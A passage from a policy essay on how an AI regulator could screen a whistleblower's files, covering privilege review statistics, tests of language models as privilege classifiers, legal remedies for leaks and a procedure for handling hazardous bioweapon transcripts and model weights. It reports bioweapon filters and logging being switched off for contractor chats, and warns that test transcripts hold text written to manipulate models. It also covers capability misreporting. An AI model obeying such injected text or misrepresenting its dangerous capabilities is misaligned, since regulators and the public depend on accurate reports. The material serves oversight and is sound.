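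The 30 leaks are harder to find. The regulator doesn't know how many there are, so before release it has a reviewer read a random sample of 1,000 of the 9,245 documents. Suppose she finds nothing protected. Under a shortcut called the rule of three, a check of *n* items that finds no errors gives about 95 percent confidence that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. Here that is 0.3 percent, or about 28 documents. The rule works because, if 0.3 percent of the documents were protected, the chance of drawing 1,000 clean ones would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

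If 30 protected documents had slipped through, the reviewer would normally find about three, and she would find none only about 3 percent of the time. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the screen did not fail badly, but weak evidence that it caught everything. To be 95 percent sure that no more than two protected documents remained, she would have to read nearly two-thirds of the released set.

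Vinjumur's *Evaluating Expertise and Sample Bias Effects for Privilege Classification in E-Discovery* cites a review in which 225 lawyers averaged 14.8 documents an hour. At that speed, reading the sample of 1,000 would take 68 hours. Reading all 400 of the engineer's files would take only 27, so for a folder of that size the regulator should have someone read everything again instead of sampling.

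### How often human reviewers agree

The rule of three assumes that the person checking recognises every protected document she reads. Studies of lawyers suggest that she won't.

Some of the most direct evidence on privilege screening dates from 2010, when a research exercise called the TREC Legal Track had professional reviewers look for legally protected messages among the emails of Enron, the failed energy company. A senior litigator wrote their instructions and ruled on a selection of their decisions. The reviewers judged 703 messages twice and gave the same answer 87 percent of the time, but most of those messages were plainly unprotected, which made agreement easy. Of the 146 messages marked as protected at least once, only 55, or 38 percent, were marked that way both times.

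The litigator also reversed 88 of 299 decisions that none of the participating teams had appealed. The organisers had deliberately included messages on which the two readings conflicted, so the error rate for ordinary messages was probably lower. *Assessing the reliability and reusability of an E-discovery privilege test collection* (2014) examined the same data and found that reviewers' disagreements with the litigator were a bigger problem than sampling error. A regulator that wants to estimate its leaks more accurately may therefore gain more from a better-qualified checker than from a larger sample.

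Reviewers also disagree about simpler questions. Barnett and Godjevac, in *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality*, compared seven teams of lawyers that had each sorted the same 12,130 groups of emails and attachments by whether a lawsuit required their disclosure. All seven agreed on 43 percent of the groups. One team marked 23 percent for disclosure and another marked 54 percent, although all had received the same training. The teams also marked privilege, but Barnett and Godjevac left that out of their analysis because under 1 percent of documents had been marked as privileged.

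More recent data show the same pattern. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) analysed junior lawyers' review of 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. An expert independently judged a random sample of 1,000. The lawyers had missed 34 percent of the documents she considered relevant, and she rejected 61 percent of the ones they had chosen. Cormack and Grossman caution that neither the expert nor the lawyers were necessarily unreasonable. Even when one archivist judged the same records twice, only 60 to 81 percent of the records he picked at least once were picked both times.

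These last two studies are about relevance, so their figures don't apply directly to privilege. But they show how much the rule of three depends on the checker's accuracy. If she recognises only two-thirds of the protected documents she reads, a clean sample of 1,000 is consistent with up to about 42 leaks instead of 28.

### Tests of software and language models

Lawyers long relied on lists of search terms to find privileged documents. Keeling et al. (2019) found that some common terms thought to be imprecise worked well, while other popular terms did not. In *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (2019), a trained model flagged documents that the search terms had missed, and about one in eight of these were privileged. Both studies predate current language models, but they still give a regulator reason to test its search terms on documents that reviewers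 have already sorted.

Newer tests use language models. In *To Redact, or not to Redact*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested two of them on the deliberative process privilege, which protects opinions and recommendations shared within a government agency before it makes a decision. They used 4,502 sentences from Clinton White House documents, of which 1,291 were protected. The models were Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an inexpensive commercial service.

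| System | Protected sentences it found | Flagged sentences that were protected |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, an older language model, in a 2025 study | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen, asked a simple question | 46% | 71% |
| Qwen, with reasoning steps and difficult examples | 80% | 54% |
| The same, with two more AI reviewers | 46% | 56% |
| Gemini, asked a simple question | 81% | 55% |

At its best, Qwen missed about 260 protected sentences and wrongly flagged about 870 others. That is too many mistakes for a regulator to release documents based on its output alone. The model could still help by flagging likely problems for a lawyer to review first. Running a model locally also lets the regulator keep unreviewed documents on its own machines instead of sending them to an outside company.

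The test was somewhat artificial because the models saw each sentence on its own, whereas a lawyer deciding on privilege would want to know who wrote it and why. The documents also came from only two officials' files. Larooij and Graus acknowledge both limits. Larger models might do better.

They also penalize the models more for missing a sentence than for wrongly flagging one. This makes sense for government papers about to be made public, but wrongly withholding a safety warning can be just as harmful. A regulator should weigh the two errors separately for each kind of file, accepting more false flags among lawyers' emails than among test results.

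Relativity's aiR, a commercial tool that uses generative AI to judge relevance, was tested on the opioid documents. It found 88 percent of the documents the expert considered relevant, but only 29 percent of the documents it selected were relevant by her standard. The expert's sample contained only 73 documents she judged relevant, so the true share found could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 94 percent. Cormack and Grossman argue that an older kind of machine learning, trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions, did about as well at lower cost. They helped develop that method, so they have an interest in the comparison, but they used the law firm's data and explain their reasoning in detail.

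Neither of these 2026 studies tested attorney-client privilege or hazardous content. A regulator would have to test any model on its own kinds of documents, including some with no lawyer's name or obviously dangerous word.

### When a second reviewer repeats the first one's mistakes

In the worked example, 30 protected documents got past the first screen. A second reviewer who also catches 90 percent, and whose mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, would find 27 of them and miss three. She would also wrongly flag about 460 additional usable documents.

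Suppose both reviewers look for lawyers' names, and 20 of the 30 leaks are notes that name no lawyer. The second reviewer will miss those 20 for the same reason as the first. She catches nine of the other ten, so 21 leaks remain. The regulator would do better to pair the privilege lawyer with someone who works differently, such as an engineer who can recognise a summary of legal advice in a technical email.

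A second reviewer can make screening worse if she can clear documents that the first one held. In one of Larooij and Graus's designs, a second AI reviewer criticised the first one's answer, and a third decided if they disagreed. When the third chose the second's answer, it wrongly cleared 476 protected sentences and correctly flagged only 129 that the first had missed. These changes largely explain why the extra reviewers cut Qwen's recall from 80 to 46 percent.

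Human reviewers had a similar effect on the opioid documents. The aiR tool found 88 percent of the relevant documents on its own, but this fell to about 60 percent when the junior lawyers had the final say. For privilege, the safer rule is to hold a document if either reviewer flags it and let a more senior lawyer decide whether to release it. The second reviewer should not see the first one's answer. In the 2010 exercise, the organisers hid the reviewers' decisions from the litigator to avoid influencing the ruling.

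### When one file matters more than the rest

Suppose one screen leaks 30 routine emails to a lawyer about office leases, and another leaks one file of the engineer's transcripts, which contain the model's answers about the nerve agent. The second error is far more dangerous, but a count of leaks would rate the second screen 30 times better.

Random sampling is also unlikely to find that file. If the transcripts were among the 9,245 released documents, a sample of 1,000 would include them only about 11 percent of the time. The checker would probably miss them and report a low error rate while the transcripts went to the case team.

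The regulator should therefore check for the most dangerous files separately. A specialist could read every test record and technical attachment, leaving only ordinary email to be sampled. The regulator could also plant harmless test files in the batch, such as a transcript with the dangerous steps replaced by nonsense, and see whether reviewers hold them back. When it reports its errors, it should list each serious leak by type and say who could open the file, because an average would hide a single serious leak.

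### How leaks come to light

Nobody can calculate an overall leak rate for filter teams from public records, because most known leaks emerged in lawsuits, and a holder who doesn't know about a leak can't sue. The known cases still show what went wrong and who noticed.

Sometimes the recipient notices that material was disclosed by mistake. In June 2026, according to Law&Crime, federal prosecutors gave defence lawyers several flash drives of evidence that mistakenly included material from a sealed report. The defence noticed six days later and told the prosecutors. No filter team was involved, but a regulator's case team could similarly find a memo that screening had missed. The regulator should not punish investigators who promptly report such a memo.

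Investigators have less reason to report a document they find useful. The National Law Review describes a dispute in the prosecution of two former OneTaste executives, both of whom were convicted by a jury. Defence filings allege that the FBI received a privileged risk assessment belonging to the company and recognised that it was privileged, but did not follow the Justice Department's filter procedures. The defence says that agents interviewed witnesses named in the assessment and built the case on weaknesses that the company's lawyers had identified. If that is accurate, the problem was the absence of any review rather than a reviewer's mistake.

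### The memos that SEC prosecutors could open

The SEC's worst known access failure shows how easily separation can fail inside an agency, although it did not involve a filter team either. The SEC can try some cases in its own administrative system, where enforcement staff act as prosecutors and a separate Adjudication group advises the commissioners on how to decide. The group's memos are confidential advice to the commissioners, who act as judges, so the prosecutors should not see them.

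The SEC's *Commission Statement Relating to Certain Administrative Adjudications* (2022) disclosed that enforcement staff had been able to open some of these memos in two cases then before the federal courts. In a second statement, the SEC (2023) added 28 pending cases in which enforcement's administrative staff had opened memos about a specific case, and 61 more covered only by general memos.

The breach happened during routine filing, when administrative staff were collecting enforcement's own memos to the commissioners for a central database. They took the memos from another office's databases, which nobody had set up to block access to the Adjudication memos, and collected some of those too without noticing the difference. They emailed some of the Adjudication memos to colleagues, who uploaded them where all enforcement staff could read them. In the case against the fund manager George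 Jarkesy, staff opened nine Adjudication memos and uploaded seven.

Senior enforcement officials also received a weekly list of pending decisions, and thirteen of these lists included short descriptions of what the Adjudication group had recommended. Better permissions on the memos would not have prevented this. A regulator that locks its filter team's files should also check whether status reports, calendars and file names reveal what those files contain.

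The SEC's investigators interviewed more than 250 current and former staff and analysed over 25 million rows of access logs. They found no evidence that the staff prosecuting the 28 cases had opened the case-specific memos before the commissioners approved the recommendations in them, or that access had affected enforcement's decisions. This is fairly strong evidence about who opened the files, because it does not depend only on people's memories. But the logs don't record what employees told one another. The review was also not fully independent, because SEC staff carried it out, with help from a consulting firm, under the General Counsel, whose office includes the Adjudication group.

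In June 2023 the SEC nevertheless dismissed 42 cases linked to the failure, according to Securities Regulation Daily's *Commission dismisses 42 cases linked…*. An agency can thus lose cases over a breach even when it finds no evidence that anyone used the material. The SEC could not have made that finding with any confidence without the logs.

### Harbor Healthcare and the copies the government kept

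A filter team can also identify privileged documents correctly and still fail to protect them. *Harbor Healthcare System, L.P. v. United States* (5th Cir. 2021) involved a Texas company that the government began investigating after two whistleblower lawsuits. Harbor's compliance director, Eric Sprott, had been working with an outside lawyer on the company's response to the investigation. In May 2017, agents searched several Harbor sites and took 3.59 terabytes of data, including Sprott's computer, phone and email. The government knew that his office contained privileged documents but did not ask the judges who issued the warrants for express permission to take them.

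Prosecutors set up a filter team from another division of the same US Attorney's office. Harbor supplied its lawyers' names and repeatedly tried and failed to meet the head of the team. In September 2018, it asked a court to order the return of its documents. The judge had the two sides test a screening plan on Sprott's email account alone, and Harbor identified 3,843 emails in it as privileged. Harbor concluded from a list of what the filter team had already released that a significant number of privileged documents had reached investigators.

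The judge then dismissed Harbor's request. He thought the screening plan protected the company, and that Harbor could ask a court to exclude the evidence if prosecutors brought charges.

The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision. By then the government had kept the documents for more than four years, including copies that it agreed were privileged. The government's lawyer said a future filter team might need the copies if the prosecutors disagreed with a privilege claim. The court replied that a filter team "serves no practical effect" if the government won't return or destroy what the team identifies as privileged.

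The ruling sent the case back to the lower court rather than ordering the documents' return. It suggested that the judge could start with documents whose privilege nobody disputed. A magistrate judge or special master could deal with the rest by category, using Harbor's logs, without reading every page.

### Return and destruction

In the Fifth Circuit, a judge considers four questions before ordering the return of documents to someone the government has not charged:

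- whether government agents showed "callous disregard" for the owner's rights;
- whether the owner has an interest in the material and a need for it;
- whether keeping it would cause the owner irreparable injury;
- whether the owner has another adequate legal remedy.

The lower court had thought Harbor didn't need the documents because it could do without the government's copies. The Fifth Circuit held that Harbor needed privacy, and that it remained injured as long as the government kept copies. Harbor therefore did not have to show that anyone had used the emails against it.

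The engineer's company would have a harder case, because she gave the lawyer's memo to the regulator voluntarily and no search took place. The company would also have to know that the regulator had the memo. But the court's reasoning about privacy also applies to copies given voluntarily, and a regulator should not keep a memo indefinitely just because the company has not complained.

Destroying files can conflict with the duty to preserve evidence for a defendant. Leaving one sealed copy with a court, as in the dispute over Daniel Richman's files, would avoid this conflict. A judge later ordered the Justice Department to return or destroy the Richman files, according to AlterNet's *Judge tells DOJ to hand over or destroy materials used to score Comey indictment*.

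### Replacing staff and excluding evidence

An investigator who has read the lawyer's memo will still remember it after returning it. The regulator can take her off the case, and a court may order it to do so. The judge will want to know what she read, whether it concerned the case, and whether she passed it on. The regulator then has to give her replacement a clean file, because her notes and interview questions would pass on the taint.

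An AI regulator may have only three people who can interpret a model's test records. If two of them have read the memo, replacing them could halt the investigation.

Excluding evidence stops the government from using a document in court, and sometimes from using other evidence it found through that document. The privilege holder normally has to establish the privilege and show that the privileged document is connected to the evidence it wants excluded. The government can respond that it had an independent source for the evidence, if its records support this.

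The objection must also come from the holder of the privilege. In the OneTaste case, the court ruled that the former executives on trial lacked standing to challenge the government's use of the company's documents because the privilege belonged to the company.

Exclusion also comes late. Harbor might never have faced charges, and then it would have had no trial at which to object. And as the Fifth Circuit pointed out, a document can remain in prosecutors' files even if they may not use it in court.

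### Dismissal and proof of prejudice

To win dismissal of the case, the most drastic remedy, a defendant usually has to show prejudice, meaning that the breach harmed the defence. In *United States v. Morrison* (1981), federal agents had met an indicted woman without her lawyer and disparaged him to her. The U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should fit the remedy to the injury, and that even a deliberate violation of the right to counsel did not justify dismissal without demonstrable prejudice or a substantial threat of it.

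A defendant would struggle to show prejudice if prosecutors read a memo about an unrelated lease, but he would have a much stronger argument if they used the defence's plan for questioning their main witness to prepare that witness. He may still have trouble proving it, because the government holds the records of what its staff read and did. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether to presume prejudice when the government intrudes deliberately.

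*Morrison* concerned the rights of a person facing criminal charges. A company contesting a civil penalty from an AI regulator would instead have to rely on its privilege and on the court's general power to keep the case fair. It would probably ask for exclusion or new staff first, and for dismissal only if those could not repair the harm. The SEC's 42 dismissals were the agency's own choice, so they do not show that a court would have required them.

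### Why these remedies cannot contain hazardous content

All of these remedies protect the holder from the government's misuse of its secrets. A court can enforce them because it can identify the parties and give them orders. But hazardous content can cause harm through anyone who obtains it, including people no court can identify.

Suppose a case team member forwards the engineer's transcripts to a contractor whose email account has been hacked. The regulator can return its copy to the company and the contractor can delete his, but neither step would remove any copy the hacker has made. Excluding the transcripts from a trial wouldn't remove it either, and replacing the case team would add new people who might need to read them.

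Here too, the regulator should not require proof of prejudice before it acts, because the leak may put the public at greater risk without putting the company at a legal disadvantage. Nor should it wait for a holder to complain or for a court to decide who is at fault. Besides the usual data-spill clean-up, it has to judge how useful the contents would be to an attacker and warn people who can make an attack harder. If the transcripts name an unusual ingredient, for example, its suppliers could watch for suspicious orders.

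If the regulator dropped its whole case because someone had read the lawyer's memo, the company might keep selling a model that helps people make nerve agents. The law should therefore let the regulator restrict a dangerous model in a separate proceeding, using test results it can obtain independently, even if a privilege breach ends its attempt to fine the company.

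## Screening one AI safety report from arrival to action

An AI regulator could screen a whistleblower's submission in seven steps, starting with a text-only message and ending with a request for the company's test records. No regulator appears to work this way yet. The procedure combines the methods of prosecutors, tax officials and nuclear inspectors with the way AI companies and government testing institutes handle dangerous results.

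The submission is invented. A woman who tests models at an AI company alleges that a model crossed the danger threshold for biological weapons in the company's own safety policy. The company released the model and told the public that it had stayed below the threshold. The tester has copied 412 files:

- one summary of the test results;
- 40 transcripts in which the model gives hazardous biological answers;
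- three emails with the company's lawyers;
- 367 internal messages, some of which reveal training methods;
- one file of model weights.

The regulator in the example can demand records and can order a company to restrict a model temporarily.

### Time limits

| Step | Normal limit | Urgent limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the first message and reply | 1 day | 4 hours |
| 2. Quarantine the files | On arrival | On arrival |
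| 3. List the files without opening them | 2 days | 12 hours |
| 4. Appoint legal and technical reviewers | 3 days | 12 hours |
| 5. Decide what happens to each class of file | 12 days | 24 hours for the test summary, 12 days for the rest |
| 6. Write the sanitised account | 14 days | 48 hours |
| 7. Ask the company for its test records | 16 days | 24 hours after the first message |

The limits for steps 3 to 7 run from the day the files arrive, except where the table gives a different start. They are judgements, though reading speed partly supports the fifth. At the rate Vinjumur cites, one person needs about 25 hours to read the 367 messages, so two reviewers can each read all of them within 12 days.

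Fourteen days is too short for a firm technical verdict. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) took more than seven weeks, even though the AI company Anthropic cooperated throughout. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, received Anthropic's evidence on 6 March, sent a first list of disagreements on 25 March and sent its completed review on 27 April. After 14 days, the sanitised account can indicate whether the allegation looks credible, but it will have to list what nobody has checked yet.

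The regulator should also publish how often it stays within its limits. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies release anonymised figures on the number of cases, their outcomes and how long they took.

### A first message with no attachments

The tester fills in the regulator's web form, which accepts text only. She states what she alleges, which model is involved, what the company told the public and whether people could soon be harmed. She also lists the type and number of files she already has. She should say whether any of them came from a lawyer, contain dangerous model output or would let someone run the model, but not describe the legal advice or paste in the output.

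An intake officer on the filter team reads her message and passes the allegation to the case team without her name. He tells her how to use an encrypted drive to deliver the files she already has, and asks her to leave out the weights. He does not ask her to collect anything else, because she could then count as the government's agent.

A text-only form may leave the regulator without the evidence, because a frightened employee may write only once or lose access to her files before the officer replies. The regulator should therefore also let people hand over a drive in person without writing first. An employee who is unsure whether a result is dangerous can get advice before she approaches the regulator. Ganz and Koch mention Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

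The tester follows most of the officer's instructions, but she delivers the whole folder, including the weights, because she worries that removing a file would look like tampering.

### Quarantine and an inventory of unopened files

A security officer takes the drive to a locked room and connects it to an offline computer, using a device that prevents any change to the drive. She makes two encrypted copies of the 411 files other than the weights, one for the reviewers and one to seal. She then locks away the original drive, which holds the regulator's only copy of the weights.

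A program lists each file's name, type, size and date, and the senders and recipients of the emails and messages. It also computes a short string called a hash for each file. The same file always produces the same hash, and almost any change to the file produces a different one. The program has to read the files to do this, but no person sees their contents.

The list is enough for a rough sorting. The weights stand out because a large model's file can be hundreds of gigabytes, and the recipients' addresses identify the emails with lawyers. But labels can mislead, for example if someone pasted a transcript into an ordinary message. Any file the officer cannot sort should get the strictest handling until a reviewer has looked at it.

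The system should log everyone who opens a file, including people with special permission. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an Anthropic setting, meant for internal use, that switched off both logging and the company's filters against biological weapons. For eleven months, the setting applied to about 50,000 people who were giving feedback on the company's models. A regulator will have to exempt its own specialists from such filters, because they need to read what the filters block, but the exemption should not switch off logging.

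### Separate legal and technical reviewers

The filter team for this submission has a privilege lawyer, a biologist with experience of weapons risks, and an engineer who understands how companies train and test models. None of them will work on the case afterwards. While the filter team works, the case team has only the tester's first message, with her name removed.

The team needs the biologist even if the engineer has tested many models. METR left one of Anthropic's claims largely unexamined because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute has addressed this by including weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers among its roughly 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A small regulator would probably have to borrow such people.

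Some of the institute's staff came from technology companies. They know how a company's tests work, but they may own shares in the accused company or have friends there. The regulator should check for both before showing them anything.

The reviewers also need a rule for files that more than one of them must review. If the lawyer finds a dangerous answer quoted in an email, she stops and asks the biologist to cover the passage. If the biologist finds a lawyer's comment in a transcript, he stops and gives the file to her.

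### Whether reviewers can judge the danger without the hazardous detail

The technical reviewers might be able to judge the allegation from the test summary, in which case nobody would have to open the 40 transcripts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. It lists 28 criteria for judging how well a company has reported a test of chemical or biological capabilities. Only one requires a sample question and answer, while others cover matters such as the exact version of the model, the number of test runs and the comparison with human experts.

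An engineer can learn a good deal by applying these criteria to the summary. For example, if the company tested the model with all its safeguards on, a low score is little guide to what the model could do for someone who got around them.

But a score does not show whether the answers would work in practice. A model might score 80 percent by repeating textbook facts or by solving the practical problems that stop most amateurs, and only the second would add much to the danger. The score also depends on the scoring rules. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recently released model, describes questions on which a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Under that rule, a model that usually gets most of the statements right could score close to zero. The report also describes removing a stray dollar sign from answers before scoring them, because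 the formatting error would have made the model look less capable than it was.

Summaries can also misstate the underlying evidence. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed a model met one of its thresholds. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but a reader of the public report could not have found the error.

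The biologist therefore reads all 40 transcripts on the offline computer and writes down what kind of help the model gave, how complete it was and how much a beginner would gain from it. A second biologist repeats the work without seeing the first one's notes. The engineer and the case team then rely on the biologists' descriptions.

Companies already use a voluntary version of this arrangement. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave sensitive details out of public reports, show those details to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publish that body's statement. METR (2025) read the redacted and full drafts of another Anthropic risk report and judged the redactions justified on balance. In these cases the company chooses what the outsider sees, whereas the regulator's biologists would have the advantage of working from files the company did not select.

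Reviewers should have written legal authority before they start. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a warning in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that researchers who study how AI helps with weapons may accidentally break national security laws or treaties. The authority should cover reading and describing the model's answers, but should not allow anyone to try them out or ask any model for missing steps.

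### Whether an AI tool may read the files

AI companies already use models to read hazardous transcripts. After Anthropic found the gap in its filters, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed in about 133 million exchanges during the affected period, which was more than people could have read. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, another 378 came from deliberate safety exercises, and 62 remained. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

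The Beam report describes a different use, in which a jury of three AI models from different developers graded answers to several biological tests. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025) proposes "spotter" models. A leading biologist would train each one to recognise a threat known only to that biologist, and the spotter would search transcripts for it in a secure setting. This would let experts check for a danger without describing it to other reviewers. But a spotter's weights might reveal the threat, so they would need as much protection as the transcripts.

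The case for an AI tool is weaker with 412 files, which people can read in a few days. The tool also brings risks of its own:

- Transcripts of safety tests often contain text that testers wrote to manipulate a model, and the same text could mislead a model that reads them later.
- Its misses are hard to detect. The Next Web does not mention any check of the exchanges that Claude Sonnet 5 did not flag.
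- The tool may come from the accused company. Anthropic had another of its models, Mythos 5, review a draft of its risk report, and the review began by acknowledging that a Claude model was assessing claims about Claude models.

The regulator could run a model from a different company on the offline computer, but only to suggest which of the 367 messages the reviewers should read first and to mark passages for a second look. The regulator should not give it the transcripts, which the biologists will read in full anyway, and should never let it clear a file for release. No public test seems to have measured how well such tools find privileged and hazardous material in the same collection.

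### A decision for each class of file

Suppose the reviewers find that 60 of the 367 messages concern the test or the company's public statement. Of those 60, two repeat a lawyer's advice and nine reveal training methods. The other 307 messages are about unrelated work.

| Files | Who decides | Decision | What the case team receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 test summary | Biologist and lawyer | Release, after removing any hazardous detail | The summary |
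| 40 transcripts | Biologists | Hold on the offline computer | A written description of the help the model gave |
| 3 emails with lawyers | Lawyer | Hold as possibly privileged | Nothing until the company can object or a court rules |
| 49 ordinary relevant messages | Lawyer and engineer | Release | The messages |
| 2 messages repeating legal advice | Lawyer | Redact | The messages without the advice |
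| 9 messages revealing training methods | Engineer | Release with limits on copying | The full messages, on screen only |
| 307 unrelated messages | Lawyer and engineer | Seal | Nothing |
| 1 file of weights | Senior official outside the case team | Seal, and never run | Nothing |

**Hazardous transcripts.** The biologists need a consistent way to grade the transcripts. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation. Researchers score the likelihood and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the two scores place their work in one of four groups, from no risk to critical risk. If the work falls in a riskier group, they may have to withhold methods or data, or stop the project.

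The framework has not been peer-reviewed, and it was written for people deciding whether to publish their own findings. Its first form takes up to 30 minutes, so completing one for each transcript could take 20 hours. The biologists could save time by sorting the transcripts into general background, practical troubleshooting and apparently new ideas, and grading each group and the set as a whole.

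The grade helps determine who else may learn the contents. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, divides test information into three tiers. Developers can publish general methods and headline results, but should share detailed threat descriptions only with trusted experts and agencies. Information about a model's specific weaknesses should go only to those who need to act on it, such as the developer and, where appropriate, the government. A weakness can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

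These tiers are a sensible guide for the transcripts, but one part of the guidance would favor the accused company too much. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level if a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold. In the tester's case, the company is accused of misreporting that level. According to the same guidance, some experts want more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous capability. The accused company made such a claim, so the regulator has good reason to ask for the evidence.

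Guidance on how long to keep hazardous transcripts is harder to find. The UK's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, keeps the details of its methods confidential and publishes only selected results. No institute seems to have published a retention rule that a regulator could copy. A reasonable rule would be to review the transcripts every 90 days and destroy them once the case and any appeal are over.

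**Training methods.** The case team may need the nine messages in full to find out what caused the danger, but outside experts can work with less. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that details of the training data can help evaluators work out what a model may have learned, but sharing them increases the risk to the developer's security and intellectual property. When security is the priority, evaluators might get only the developer's standing instructions to the model and a list of the model's tools and permissions. The regulator could give outside experts only this information at first, and require a written reason before giving them more.

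### Keep, return or destroy the weights

The company's filters run on its own servers, so they do not restrict anyone who has a copy of the weights. There seems to be no public precedent for a regulator receiving weights from an insider.

The best reason to keep the weights is that the regulator could repeat the biological test itself. The weights would also prove which version the tester meant if the company later changed the model. But the allegation is that the company misreported a test result, and the weights contain neither the result nor the public statement. Holding the file would also make the regulator a target for thieves and foreign spies, and the company could challenge evidence from a copy it never agreed to provide.

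Government testers already have a safer way to examine models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces agreements for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI has run more than 40 evaluations, that companies supply versions with weaker safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI is also researching ways to test a model while keeping it confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. An AI regulator with similar access would not need the tester's copy, but it would have to check that the company provided the same version.

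Returning the weights would respect the company's ownership but achieve little, since the company still has the original. The company would learn only that somebody had taken a copy. Few employees can normally access a leading model's weights, so the company could then identify the tester within hours.

Destroying the file at once would eliminate the danger posed by the regulator's copy, but it could also destroy evidence. If prosecutors later accused the tester of theft, her lawyer might want to prove what she took and that she gave it only to the regulator.

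The best compromise is to keep the original drive sealed for up to 30 days, with two officials each holding part of the key. During that time, the regulator asks a judge in private whether anyone is likely to need the weights as evidence. Unless the judge orders otherwise, the regulator then destroys the drive and keeps the hash, the file size and a signed record of the destruction. The other 411 files survive in the two copies. If the company later produces its own file and the hashes match, the regulator can show that the tester had the same file. A mismatch would prove little, because converting the file to another format changes the hash.

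**Telling the company that the weights were copied outside its systems.** The company has an interest in knowing, especially if the tester still has a copy on her laptop. But it can't disable a copied file of weights the way it can disable a stolen password, so it could mainly just look for the person responsible. The regulator should first deal with any remaining copies through the tester or her lawyer. It should warn the company if there are signs that someone else has obtained the file.

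The company may discover the copying on its own. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Moran introduced in the U.S. House in June, would require developers of certain high-risk models to tell the Secretary of Commerce within seven days if they had evidence that someone had taken their weights. The Secretary could pass the report to law enforcement, which might then search for a thief while another part of the government held the file. The regulator would need a contact at the Commerce Department who could learn that the file was in official hands without learning who had sent it.

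### The sanitised account

The biologist and the lawyer write the account together, and someone who has seen none of the files checks that it makes sense. It might read:

> A company's own tests allegedly showed that a model now on sale crossed the company's danger threshold for biological weapons, but the company told the public that the model was below it. Two specialists have examined test records and consider the allegation credible, though they have not confirmed that the records are complete. The company's full test results and the drafts of its public statement would confirm or disprove the allegation. This account leaves out hazardous model output, possible legal advice and commercial secrets.

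It doesn't give the number of transcripts or mention the weights, because either detail could help the company match the account to what one employee copied. It does say that material is missing. METR kept a similar right in its 2026 review, where Anthropic could remove sensitive information but METR could disclose that it had been removed. Anthropic could also veto the whole review while the process was in a trial phase. A regulator should not give a company it is investigating that veto.

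The writers should try describing an incident more generally before they delete it. When Mythos 5 reviewed Anthropic's draft risk report, it criticized, among other things, the complete redaction of one incident, which it said Anthropic could have published in a more abstract form. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. In the tester's case, the writers could describe the result as "practical help with a step that usually defeats beginners," so that the case team understands why it matters without learning what the step is.

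The case team gets the account by day 14, and so does the outside oversight body.

### Asking the company for its test records

The case team writes the request from the sanitised account, the cleared files and the company's public statements. It begins with an order to preserve all relevant records. It then asks for:

- every biological weapons test of models released in the past year, including tests that staff stopped or left out of the final report;
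- the exact version tested and the safeguards that were switched on;
- the questions' scoring rules, and any changes to them after the first results;
- the score from each run as well as the average;
- the result that the company had decided would cross its threshold, and when it decided this;
- the date when managers received the results and the date of release;
- any disagreement among staff about what the results meant;
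- drafts of the public statement.

Much of this list follows criteria that McCaslin and colleagues designed to judge how clearly a company reports a test. A company can report a poor test clearly, so the engineer and the biologists still have to assess the test itself. To avoid making new copies of dangerous answers, the company should keep its transcripts on its own premises and let the biologists read them there.

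The company has 14 days to reply, and the regulator should expect to write again. Rep. Casar's office published a follow-up letter to Anthropic about incidents in its safety tests after he found Anthropic's first response inadequate. One of his questions had asked about evidence other than transcripts. A regulator that asks only for transcripts could miss internal messages about what staff concluded from them.

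On one view, the regulator should tell the company early, because the company can claim privilege over the three emails, explain an error in the test summary and fix the model sooner than anyone else. The request also might not expose the tester, since it names no source and asks for records that any regulator might want.

The timing of the regulator's request could expose the tester. If the request arrives 16 days after the tester copied the folder, the company may check who has recently opened its biological test results. There seem to be no published figures on how often a first request leads a company to the source, so the regulator cannot assume the risk is small.

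The regulator could reduce the risk by sending the same request to every company that released a comparable model in the past year. This means more work for the regulator and for companies that have done nothing wrong, but it might uncover other problems by prompting companies to search their own records. According to Casar's letter, Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and found an incident that had gone unnoticed for about three months. On balance, the broader request is worth the extra work when there is no immediate danger.

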